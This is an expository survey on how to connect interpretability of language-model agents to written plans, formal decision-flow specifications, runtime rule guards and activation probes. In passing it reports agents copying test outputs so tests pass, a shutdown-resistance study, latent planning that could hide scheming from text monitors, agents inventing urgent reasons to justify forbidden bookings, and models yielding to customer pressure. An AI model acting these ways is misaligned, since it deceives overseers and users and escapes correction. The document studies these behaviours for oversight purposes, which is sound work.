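# Linking internal mechanisms to plans and expected decision flows in language-model agents

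## Plans, mechanisms and decisions in a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model reads a task and whatever else the program has shown it so far, then writes an action, such as a search query, a shell command or a click on a web page. The program carries out the action, appends the result to the text and runs the model again. Coding assistants that search a repository, edit files and rerun the tests work this way. A single run can take hundreds of steps. At each step, the model computes the action from the text using billions of numbers set during training, rather than following a rule written by a programmer.

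People who build and supervise agents describe them in terms of plans. They might say that an agent is trying to reproduce a bug, that it will then patch the parser, and that it will undo the patch if the tests still fail. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a neural network computes its outputs, instead describes the network in terms of vectors and weights. Researchers have begun to connect the two descriptions, mostly on small tasks. The practical hope is that an engineer could write down in advance how an agent should reach its decisions, and then check whether the network reaches them that way.

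### The agent loop

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, give the loop a compact notation, in which t counts the steps of a run:

- x_t = enc(o_t). The program converts the raw observation o_t, such as a web page or an error message, into tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads.
- h_t = u(h_{t−1}, x_t). An update rule u folds the new observation into the history h_t.
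- a_t = π(h_t, x_t). The policy π maps the history and the current observation to an action a_t.
- E_{t+1} = f_env(E_t, a_t). The action changes the state E of the environment (the website, the file system), and the new state yields the next observation, o_{t+1}.

A trajectory is the full sequence of observations, reasoning and actions in one run. The history h_t includes the text in the model's context window, which is the text the model can process at once. It also includes longer-term memory, which consists of information learned in training and information the program fetches from outside.

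Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, describe the language model as an agent's reasoning engine, with a surrounding program that supplies perception, memory, tools and feedback. When an agent fails, the cause may therefore be an outdated search result rather than a fault in the model.

A single action a_t also takes many passes through the network, because a language model produces one token per pass. A thirty-token shell command takes thirty passes, and more if the model first reasons in writing. Asking when the agent decided can therefore mean asking for a step of the trajectory, a token within that step, or a layer within one pass.

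### Inside one pass of the network

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of up to tens of thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes at a given layer and token position are called its activations there.

Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared it to a communication channel: the stream does no processing itself, and all the layers communicate through it. If one leaves out a rescaling step, a layer does this:

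residual stream after the layer = residual stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The attention output comes from several attention heads working in parallel. Each head moves information between token positions by scoring how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, taking a weighted mixture of information from those positions, and adding the result to the current position's stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the final position's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks the next token from those scores.

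Because layers only add to the residual stream, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the stream at any depth as a sum. At layer 20, it is the original token vector plus forty contributions, twenty from attention and twenty from MLPs. A researcher can examine any of these contributions, delete it, or replace it with the corresponding one from another run.

This design means that plans can persist across both layers and tokens. Elhage and colleagues observed that information added to the stream stays there unless a later component removes it, so an intention computed at layer 10 can still be present at layer 30. Attention heads also read from earlier positions, so something the network computed while reading the task can affect an action hundreds of tokens later, provided the program has kept that text in the context window.

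Individual numbers in these vectors are poor units of explanation because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features that correspond to a recognisable concept. A feature can be a direction or a unit that a second model has learned to pick out. Barez and colleagues ask that a feature's activation predict the presence of the concept, and that changing the activation change the behaviour associated with the concept. They also warn that, although researchers have found a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests, other structures in the same network may contribute to refusal.

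*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes components from features. A component, such as an attention head, is a place where computation happens. A feature is a hypothesis about a variable that the model uses. We know that head 7 in layer 12 exists because it is part of the architecture, but we could be wrong that some direction stands for "the tests have passed".

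A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that performs an identifiable task. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges are the flow of information between them. The standard small example is a pair of attention heads in different layers. The first head records at each position which token came just before. When the current token is "Marie", the second head finds an earlier position where "Marie" was the preceding token and copies the token at that position, perhaps "Curie". Elhage and colleagues named heads of the second kind induction heads and found them only in models with at least two attention layers, as one would expect if one head relies on another's output. Most current methods for finding circuits explain a single output token, whereas an agent's run can include several hundred actions.

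### Three levels of description

We can describe an agent at any moment on three levels. The lowest level consists of components and activations. The middle level consists of plan variables: the current subgoal, a branch condition ("has the bug been reproduced?"), and the next intended action. The highest level is the observable, logged sequence of actions.

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a faulty function, and it next opens the test file, which adds one line to the log. The agent may have opened the file to learn what the function should return, or to copy the expected outputs into the function so that the tests pass even though the fault remains. Or its instructions may have told it to read every file in the folder, in which case the action has no bearing on the repair. The three cases differ in what the agent would do if circumstances changed. If the literal outputs were removed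 from the test file, an agent trying to copy them would look elsewhere, while an agent trying to understand the function could work from the documentation.

Real cases are harder to interpret. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined a test environment, built by Palisade Research, in which models sometimes resist being shut down. The team concluded from Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning that the model was making a misguided attempt to finish its task rather than to preserve itself. The resistance disappeared when the prompt gave shutdown priority. Some doubt remains, because a weak tendency toward self-preservation that yields to a clear order would produce the same result.

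Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a list of active features cannot replace the middle level, because a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Identifying the whole proposition is not enough either. An agent could take "the tests pass" to be true, aim to make it true, or suppose it to work out what would follow. These states lead to different actions, and a list of concepts does not distinguish them.

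Chalmers's example of a very simple system with a goal is a thermostat, which represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims at 70. "Goal" and "intention" here mean states that play that sort of role in producing behaviour, so using these terms does not require a view on whether language models have minds.

The middle level, plan variables, is the least secure of the three because researchers have to infer it, whereas they can record activations and actions. A network may contain no single quantity that matches "the current subgoal". Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) state in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to agents.

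### What researchers mean by planning

In papers on language models, "planning" often refers to different things, and much of the apparent disagreement between the papers comes from this difference in meaning.

In the weakest sense, a model plans when it represents a future word. A model that writes one token at a time can still complete a rhyming couplet, which suggests that it represents the rhyme word before writing it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a smaller example. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an", and the right choice depends on "accountant", a word it has not yet written. Hanna and Ameisen require that the representation cause both the later word and the wording that leads up to it. Being able to predict the later word from the activations is not enough, because a model that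 only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on has highly predictable future tokens without planning anything. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives a similar formal definition.

To hold a subgoal, an agent needs a state that represents an intermediate result and keeps influencing its actions until it reaches that result. Aghzal and colleagues give the example of a web agent whose task is to find Cristiano Ronaldo's World Cup statistics on ESPN's site. The agent searches for the player's statistics, clicks a result with his name and lands on Wikipedia. Both actions are well formed. The agent seems to have held the subgoal "find his statistics" but dropped the part about ESPN, though the log alone is not enough to establish that. Some evidence suggests that language models carry information about future steps. Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Future*,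 found that middle and upper layers encode a few upcoming decisions, to some extent, when the model plans successfully.

A stricter definition of planning requires an agent to compare options. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They tested this on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Small classifiers trained on the network's activations recovered, for each square of the board, the direction in which the agent would later push a box off it. In some positions, the decoded route first followed a short path, then switched to a longer one because the short path was blocked. When the researchers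 altered these internal plans, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly.

That is about as strong as evidence for internal planning gets, but the Sokoban agent is a recurrent network working on an eight-by-eight grid, not a language model. *Internal Planning in Language Models* treats how far ahead a model computes and how much it considers alternative continuations as separate properties. This seems right, because a model could settle on one distant word without representing any alternative to it. Agent designers sometimes build the comparison of alternatives into the surrounding program instead. *Agents in the Large* (2026) cites CoALA, a well-known design in which planning means proposing candidate actions, evaluating them and selecting one.

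Aghzal and colleagues use "planning" most broadly, for whatever computations drive a model's choice of actions over a trajectory. This sense matters most for agents, but nearly every agent meets it. An agent that always searches, opens the first result and summarises it would be planning in this sense but not in any stricter one. Likewise, a finding about rhyme words provides little evidence about whether an agent weighs one course of action against another.

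Plans also differ in where they occur. Many models write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before the answer or action, and this text may state a plan that an observer can read directly. Latent planning takes place in the model's activations and does not appear in the output. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes the same distinction.

A written plan influences what the model does, because the model reads it as part of the history at every later token. But the plan may be a poor account of how the model chose. Zhu and colleagues caution that a fluent rationale may not reflect the computation that produced the output. For example, the coding agent could write "I will read the tests to understand the specification" and then copy the outputs. Hanna and Ameisen raise the safety concern that a model that plans latently could scheme without alerting anyone who monitors its text.

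### Expected decision flow

An expected decision flow is a written model of which plan variables an agent should have, what should influence each one, in what order the agent should settle them, and which actions may follow. The phrase is not standard and seems to have no agreed technical definition. The nearest published wording is in the *ATLIS framework* from the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute. One of the framework's steps is "Linking Internal Mechanisms to Expected Planning and Behaviors", which it describes as connecting circuit activity to an agent's reasoning steps and anticipated action sequences.

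For the coding agent, the flow might include three variables: a diagnosis of the fault, whether the agent has reproduced it, and the next edit. The source code and the error message should influence the diagnosis. The literal outputs in the test file should influence the edit only through the diagnosis. The agent should decide on the diagnosis before the edit. If it has failed to reproduce the fault, it may gather more information or ask for help but may not change the code. An agent that handles refunds would need other variables, such as the customer's eligibility, but its flow would have the same four parts.

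A list of permitted actions would miss the case that matters here, although it would be much easier to write and enforce. An agent could read the source, reproduce the fault, write down a sensible diagnosis and then paste in the expected outputs from the test file. The actions are in the right order, but the test file influenced the edit directly, and that kind of influence runs through the activations.

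The first question is whether researchers can connect the three levels, so that a claim about a subgoal or a branch condition becomes a claim about particular activations that an experiment could refute. The second is whether this connection is good enough, over whole runs of agents that people use, to check an agent against a decision flow written beforehand.

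## Writing down the expected decision flow

If an operator tells an agent to "check the order before refunding it," it is unclear whether the agent has to look the order up or may rely on the customer's receipt, and whether a lookup that returns an error counts as a check. Almost any run satisfies some reading of the instruction. To make it testable, the operator has to name the variables, say how to determine their values, and be able to describe a run that would violate the instruction.

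Take an invented agent that handles refund requests for a shop. It can look up an order, pay the refund, escalate the case to a member of staff, or refuse. Three variables describe its decision:

- V (verified) is true if the shop's records show that the order exists and belongs to the customer.
- L (over the limit) is true if the refund would exceed 200 euros.
- D is the decision: refuse, escalate or pay.

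| V | L | D |
|---|---|---|
| false | true or false | refuse |
| true | true | escalate |
| true | false | pay |

With this table and the shop's records, anyone can work out the correct decision for a request and compare it with the agent's. The table doesn't specify when the agent must look up the order or what else may influence the decision.

### The same rules in three forms

A finite-state machine lists the situations an agent can be in and the events that lead from one to the next. For the refund agent:

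| State | Permitted event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | lookup finds no matching order | Unverified |
| Start | lookup finds the order, amount over the limit | Over limit |
| Start | lookup finds the order, amount within the limit | Within limit |
| Unverified | refuse | Done |
| Over limit | escalate | Done |
| Within limit | pay | Done |

Any event without a row is a violation, so paying straight from Start fails. Looking up the same order twice is harmless, but it also fails unless the author adds rows for it.

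Linear temporal logic (LTL) instead states separate rules about a whole run. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic: G means "at every step from here on", F means "at some step from here on", and "p W q" means that p holds until q does, or throughout if q never happens. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls temporal logic the dominant specification language for verifying language-model agents. A first attempt at the refund policy might be:

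- ¬pay(x) W verified(x). The agent never pays for order x before a lookup has verified order x.
- G(over_limit(x) → G ¬pay(x)). Once a lookup shows that x is over the limit, the agent never pays for it.
- F(pay(x) ∨ escalate(x) ∨ refuse(x)). The agent eventually makes a decision.

Without the x, a lookup of one order would allow a refund on another. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about an agent that must check the distance before booking a business trip. A check for Toronto to Chicago must not count for Toronto to Montreal.

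An agent that refuses every customer without looking anything up satisfies all three rules, even though they look like a fair summary of the policy. The state machine rejects this agent because it allows only the behavior its author wrote down, while temporal rules allow anything they don't forbid. To match the state machine, the temporal rules must also require a lookup before any decision, limit the agent to one decision, and include an obligation for each row of the decision table. One such obligation is G(within_limit(x) → F pay(x)), where within_limit(x) marks a lookup that finds a valid order within the limit.

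For a single order, the two forms can express the same policy, and software can translate such rules into a state machine automatically. Some requirements need a richer logic than basic temporal logic. An agent that samples its output may break a rule only occasionally, and a probabilistic logic called PCTL can require that a rule hold with at least a given probability. Basic temporal logic also cannot express a cap on the rate of false alarms over a rolling window because, as *SoK* (2026) points out, it cannot do the arithmetic.

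A causal model says what determines each variable:

- V := the order record matches the customer
- L := the amount on the record exceeds 200 euros
- D := refuse if V is false; escalate if V and L are true; pay if V is true and L is false

The symbol := means "is set by", so the equations imply predictions about interventions. If someone forced V from true to false and left everything else in place, D would have to become "refuse". While V is false, changing L must not change D. The customer's name, tone and threats to post a bad review do not appear in the equation for D, so they may affect D only through V or L, if at all. For example, if someone made the customer's message angrier but left V and L alone, D would have to stay the same.

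An LTL formula cannot express that omission, because a formula is true or false of a single run, whereas "tone makes no difference" is a claim about at least two runs. Computer scientists call such properties hyperproperties. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) lists them among the things its rule language for agents cannot express, with non-interference between parallel tool calls as the example. The causal model does not specify the order in which the agent should call its tools, so the refund agent needs both a causal model and one of the other two forms.

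### Where the expected flow comes from

The operator's policy is the obvious source for the expected decision flow, but it is hard to translate into formal rules. Anand and colleagues do this with a loop of language models. One model turns the company manual into rules, and another writes test runs and labels each as compliant or not. A program then finds the cases where rules and labels conflict, and a third model resolves the conflicts that the first two cannot. If the rules and labels match at the end, that is some evidence that the rules fit the manual, but the researchers stress that it is not proof. Compliance fell when they used weaker models for the translation.

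In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules from short descriptions of risks, and some of the rules were too broad or too narrow. Given a guideline against pouring liquids where this would do harm, it banned pouring altogether, so the agent could no longer water a houseplant. Its rule for protecting critical configuration files could miss files that the examples had not named. The results were better in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), where Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated a shop's policy into rules that gave the same test results as handwritten ones, although it added some unnecessary checks.

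A planning algorithm can also supply the expected flow. If someone can model the whole environment, as in Sokoban, the algorithm can compute a best sequence of actions, which the agent is then expected to follow. But several plans are often equally good, and the algorithm picks one arbitrarily. Most agents also work in environments that no one can model completely, such as a shop with unpredictable customers, so this source is unavailable for them.

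Many agents write a plan before they act, and an operator could treat that plan as the specification for the run. The plan would fit the task better than a general policy does, but checking the run against it tests only whether the agent does what it wrote. A refund agent that writes "the receipt looks genuine, so I will pay" and then pays has followed its plan but broken the policy. An agent that abandons its plan because a lookup returned something unexpected may have behaved well. An operator would do better to compare the plan with the policy before comparing the run with the plan.

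The last source is the agent's own past behaviour. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) learns a state machine from recorded runs of HackingBuddyGPT, an agent that tries to gain administrator rights on a Linux computer. The agent used the model DeepSeek V4 Flash and ran 20 times on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable machines, with at most 20 turns per run.

Raw commands and outputs vary too much for a learning algorithm to find patterns in them. The same model therefore proposed categories for the actions and for what they revealed, merged categories that meant the same thing, and rewrote each run as a sequence of category pairs. The Alergia algorithm then arranged each machine's 20 sequences as a tree and merged nodes with similar continuations. The result is a Markov chain, a state machine with a probability on each transition.

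On one machine, a configuration mistake let any user run commands as administrator. According to the learned chain, the agent took over the machine immediately in 30% of cases after seeing this mistake, and kept exploring first in the rest. The researchers acknowledge that the chain does not explain the delay. For another machine, they trimmed a 57-state chain to 7 states, which showed that the crucial step was reading the command history.

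Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested whether the chains held usable knowledge by using them to guide smaller models. Ministral 14B succeeded in 1 of 60 runs unaided and in 23 of 60 when software tracked its position in the chain and suggested one step at a time. A fixed summary of the most common successful path helped much less, and the 8B version of the model went from 3 successes to 1.

The chains therefore capture some of how to do the task, but they may not work as a specification, and the researchers leave run-time monitoring to future work. A learned flow describes what the agent usually does, including its mistakes. Malformed commands recurred on the machine with the configuration mistake, and a monitor built from that machine's chain would accept them as normal. If past refund agents gave in to threats, a flow learned from their runs would include that too. Twenty runs will also miss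 rare branches, good or bad. I expect such models to be more useful for detecting that an agent has changed, such as after an update, than for deciding whether it behaves correctly.

### Checking actions against the rules

Once the rules exist, a program can check each action the agent proposes before carrying it out. In AgentSpec, every rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In that format, a refund rule might read:

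```
rule @no_unverified_refund
trigger pay
check !order_verified
enforce stop
end
```

A rule can stop the agent, require a person to approve the action, prompt the model to reconsider, or trigger a preset action.

Wang and colleagues tested such rules on a simulated household robot. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it carried out none, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Reading a rule and evaluating its condition took a few milliseconds, compared with about 10 seconds for a whole run. The researchers wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the test set, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the rules would handle hazards that nobody anticipated.

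Their results for a code-writing agent give a better idea of false alarms. Across all risk categories, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, and many of the other 89 did not contain the intended fault. The researchers inspected the flagged programs as a user would and let 58 through as harmless, about one in six.

Kamath and colleagues focus on rules about the sequence of an agent's actions. Their system, Agent-C, can require that before an agent opens a customer's order, it has successfully identified the customer and the order belongs to that customer. Another rule allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. To enforce it, Agent-C queries the shop's database, since the record of the run may not show how the customer paid. When the model proposes a call, a solver checks whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy the rules. If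 none could, the model has to generate a different call.

The researchers tested it on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 115 retail tasks:

| Guard | Runs that kept the rules | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard (a language model judges each call) | 77.1% | 9.6% |
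| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

The 100% follows from the design, because Agent-C executes only calls that satisfy the rules. The last column is more informative, because it shows that completed tasks doubled. The comparison with AgentSpec depends on how well Kamath and colleagues wrote the rules in AgentSpec's language. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec completed slightly more than Agent-C with the same model (38.7% against 35.8%).

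Stronger models have less need for a guard that enforces the rules, except when users press them to break those rules. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the retail rules in 93% of ordinary runs. In 17 scenarios where the customer pressed for something forbidden, it followed them in 23.5% and completed the harmful action in 29.4%. In one case, it tried to send a refund to the customer's PayPal account, although the customer had paid by card. With Agent-C, it completed none of the harmful actions.

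On Qwen3-32B, the average time for an ordinary task rose from 333 seconds to 480 with Agent-C and to 409 with AgentSpec. These increases are far larger than the milliseconds that Wang and colleagues measured for evaluating a rule, probably because a rejected call makes the model generate more text and a guarded run may last longer.

Blocking an action also does not tell the agent what to do instead. Anand and colleagues found that agents under other guards often kept repeating the blocked call. Their system, MENTOR, returns the rule that the agent broke and a call that would comply. MENTOR also enforces obligations, such as "eventually make a decision." An agent cannot break such a rule while the run is still going, so MENTOR prevents it from finishing until it has met its obligations or reached a limit on the number of calls.

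A task counted as a success only if all five attempts at it succeeded. GPT-5.4 mini's success rate rose from 34% to 61% on airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on retail tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 barely improved on retail tasks (23% to 26%, within the margin of error). The added delay was negligible. A separate language model interpreted the request and the tool outputs, which cost at most 1.2 US cents per task.

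Enforcement can also reduce compliance. Elkoussy and Perez tested two versions on seven models. The first blocked a call with a warning but allowed it if the agent insisted. It improved compliance for five models and slightly lowered it for the two that had started with the highest scores. The second, stricter version ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. It was the worst setting for four of the seven models because it gave them no chance to recover.

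### How detailed the specification should be

A loose specification passes runs that it should fail, such as those of the agent that refuses everyone. Elkoussy and Perez found a real case of this. They asked models where certain functions were defined in a code repository, and required every file name and number in the answer to appear in the output of some tool. An answer that contains no file names or numbers satisfies this rule automatically. When they told the models to answer only from evidence or refuse, more answers passed, but most of the extra passes were refusals. Anand and colleagues found another loose check in SOP-Bench, a published benchmark whose evaluator ignored the arguments of tool calls and so accepted some incorrect runs. Under such an evaluator, the refund agent would pass even if it paid the wrong amount.

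A tight specification can fail runs that it should pass. In the main benchmark of Elkoussy and Perez, a program carries out each procedure once, and the rules come from that reference run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of the tasks but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls. The researchers attribute many such violations to shortcuts, such as making several calls at once when the procedure required them in sequence. Yet the model also passed 96% of the checks on exact arguments, including values computed from earlier outputs, so some of the reordered runs may have been good alternatives. The prescribed order might still matter in a hospital, but someone has to decide that, because a reference run doesn't show whether its order is necessary.

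Partial credit does not remove the problem. Elkoussy and Perez score a run as

C = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules)

A weighted score is useful for training, which needs a signal that the model is improving. But it can mislead as a measure of safety, so some rules have to be absolute. For example, if "never pay before verifying" carries a tenth of the weight, an agent that breaks only that rule still scores 0.9.

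A sensible approach is to specify whatever would cause harm if it went wrong and leave the rest open. For the refund agent, that means specifying the lookup before the decision, the decision table, and the amount and recipient of the payment. The agent may still look up an order twice or ask the customer a question first. MENTOR takes a similar approach. It allows any safe call, even one that makes no progress, and only reminds the agent of what it still has to do.

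The author can also test the specification before using it on an agent. This takes a set of runs that differ in unimportant ways and should all pass, plus, for each rule, at least one run that breaks only that rule. Testing a causal model instead takes pairs of cases, such as polite and angry versions of the same request. A causal model can also be too strict. For example, if D included the wording of the reply, the model would rule out apologising to an angry customer.

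### A permitted action for a forbidden reason

Suppose a customer with a valid order for 80 euros threatens to post a bad review. The agent looks up the order, finds it and pays. The state machine accepts the run and every temporal rule holds. The log would be the same whether the agent paid because the order was valid and within the limit or because of the threat.

The agent's reason for paying matters little in this case, because the program that checks the rules can work out V and L from the shop's records and would stop the agent if a threat led to a payment that the policy forbids. The reason matters more when a variable depends on the agent's judgement. Suppose the records are incomplete and the agent has to determine V from a photograph of a receipt. If it writes "verified" and pays, its actions comply with the rules, but the threat may have influenced its judgement of the receipt.

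Anand and colleagues saw something similar. Their travel manual allowed business class only if there was an urgent reason and no economy seat, and unguarded agents often invented an urgent reason and tried to book business class. In MENTOR, a separate language model reads the original request to check whether it gives such a reason, rather than relying on the agent's claim. This works when the fact can be established without relying on the agent.

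In the repository questions, a rule that requires evidence from a tool detects when a model answers from memory without opening a file, but it would not detect a model that opens the right file and then answers from memory anyway. Elkoussy and Perez found that 20.9% of the answers passed the rule, but when they had another language model judge whether the tool outputs supported each answer, it approved 6.4%.

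An operator can learn more by running the same request again without the threat. If the decision changes while V and L stay the same, the threat had an influence that the causal model rules out. Because agents sample their outputs, the operator needs to run each version several times. This test covers only the influences that someone thought to vary, and it doesn't show how the agent reached its decision. An agent that pays whenever the message contains a well-formed order number would make the right choice for nearly every honest customer with a small claim, with or without a threat, even if it never used the result of its lookup.

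In the causal model, V itself drives the decision. To test that directly, researchers would have to change V inside the network without changing the text of the request or the lookup result. They would first need to find out whether the agent's activations represent V.

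## Reading plan variables from activations with probes

A probe is a small model that predicts a plan variable from a network's activations. To find out whether the refund agent's activations represent V (whether the order is verified), a researcher would train a probe on activations from many runs and test it on other runs. If the probe predicts V well on those runs, the activations contain information about V, but the agent might not use that information to decide.

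### How to train and test a probe

To train a probe for V, the researcher first runs the agent on, say, 2,000 refund requests and labels each run with the value of V from the shop's records. Labeling the runs by what the agent did would instead produce a probe for the decision D. If the agent nearly always pays valid claims and refuses invalid ones, the researcher can't tell the two probes apart. The researcher therefore needs plenty of requests in which V and D differ, such as valid orders over the limit.

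The next step is to choose which layers and tokens to probe. Researchers usually run the finished transcript through the model again and save the activations they want. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which covers 18 tool-calling models, saved only the final token's activations at every fifth layer to reduce storage. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cut each agent run after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10, and saved the last token's activations at four of the model's 40 layers.

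The meaning of a probe's result depends on the token position. Before the lookup returns, the agent has no access to V, so a probe that predicts V there probably relies on a clue in the requests, such as a product that appears mostly in fraudulent claims. Just after the lookup, the answer is in the text, and the probe may detect little more than the words "order found". The most useful position for checking a decision flow is just before the agent acts, provided it has not already written down its conclusion.

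The simplest probe is linear:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

The vector h contains the activations, w contains one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results, adds b, and converts the total into a probability p. Training adjusts w and b to make p high for verified orders and low for the rest. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far h lies along it. For a variable with several values, such as D, the probe computes one score per value. A non-linear probe, usually a small MLP, adds a hidden layer between the activations and the output, so it can find patterns that no single direction captures.

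Activations from the same run resemble one another, so each run has to go entirely into either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, the probe can recognise a customer from step 3 and give the right answer at step 4 without learning anything about V. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) divided the questions into five groups and scored each group with a probe trained on the other four. The agent study with the 40-layer model grouped its data by task. This is stricter than grouping by run when an agent attempts the same task several times, because a probe could otherwise learn which tasks tend to fail. The researcher should also choose the layer on separate validation data, because trying 40 layers on the test set and reporting the best one will make almost any probe look better than it is.

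Accuracy can mislead when one label is rare. In the chain-of-thought study, only 17% of the states from Llama 3.1 8B had the positive label, so a probe that always predicted the negative label would have been right 83% of the time. The researchers reported AUROC instead, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect probe scores 1.

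The probe should also beat simple predictors that don't use the activations. *Where's the Plan?* used a baseline that predicted future tokens only from how common each token was. For V, a better baseline would be a classifier that takes the transcript as input. If it does as well as the probe, the probe gives the operator no information beyond what is already in the transcript.

### When the probe works out the answer itself

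A network's activations may preserve nearly everything in its input, so a large enough probe can learn to compute a variable from them even if the network never did. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed how serious this problem can be. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always have tag 17. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so any probe that predicts them must have memorised each word's tag.

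They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 20 points on the meaningless one. Dropout, the most popular way to regularize such probes at the time, did not reliably help.

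Control tasks can also change which layer looks better. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second-layer probes were more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that word identity is easier to read from it.

Selectivity does not isolate what the probe contributes, because the score on a control task also depends on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when a random language model replaced the trained one.

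For agents, the control labels have to keep the structure of a run. If V is true at step 5, it will usually be true at step 6, and shuffling the labels one by one would destroy that pattern. The control in *Refit the Probe* (2026) keeps each sequence of labels intact and assigns it to a different input sequence. On a task of tracking whether a count was odd or even, control probes stayed within 0.2 points of 50%, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%. The agent study with the 40-layer model also tested its software on random noise, which should give chance performance, and on a feature that contained the outcome, which should give better than chance performance.

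Training a probe on random labels can show that it memorises, but not that it works out the plan itself. Suppose an agent's activations contain a map of a maze, and a large probe learns to find the shortest route on that map. The probe will predict the agent's moves well but fail on random labels, because those labels don't depend on a route. A better control would be to train the same probe directly on the map. If it predicts the moves equally well, its accuracy on the activations is no evidence that the agent had planned a route.

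### Early evidence from blocks and stories

Men and colleagues looked for signs of future decisions in language models solving Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a player rearranges coloured blocks one at a time. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2-chat and Vicuna, on optimal solutions. On the hardest puzzles, with six blocks and six steps, the models completed 61% and 63% of the plans. The researchers took 400 correctly solved cases and trained probes to predict the colour of the block involved in each upcoming step.

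At the first step, a linear probe on Llama-2 predicted the colour for the sixth step with an accuracy of 0.51, compared with about 0.17 for guessing among six colours. Accuracy rose as the sixth step came closer, and non-linear probes showed the same trends. But with a fifth of the cases held out, the test set had only 80 examples, so the margin of error is about 11 points either way. The reported figure is also the maximum that the probe reached.

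A more basic difficulty is that the prompt contains the goal state. The last step of a solution often puts a block in its goal position, so a probe could get the sixth colour from the model's representation of the goal. Men and colleagues also blocked attention to the colours in all earlier steps and then restored one step at a time. Restoring the second step raised the probability of the correct sixth decision by up to 0.24. They took this as causal support for looking ahead, but a model that never looked ahead would also need to know which blocks had already moved.

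In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations at the end of the prompt predict features of the whole answer. They chose six features that the first token could not reveal: the answer's length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal that appears in a story, the option chosen after an explanation, whether an answer is correct, and whether the model's stance on a claim matches the truth. Small MLP probes beat the baselines on all six, and still did so when trained on one dataset and tested on another, such as training on school arithmetic and testing on competition mathematics.

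The probes for the animal and for correctness did well at the start of the answer, worse in the middle and better again towards the end. Dong and colleagues interpreted this as the model starting with an overall plan, then focusing on local word choice, and returning to the plan as the context filled in. When they asked models to estimate the length of their own answers, the estimates were much worse than the probe's. This shows at least that a probe can recover something the model doesn't report when asked.

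Not all of these results are evidence of planning. Hard mathematics problems need more steps than easy ones, so a probe that detects difficulty will predict the number of steps even if the model works out each step as it reaches it. Difficulty probably predicts correctness too.

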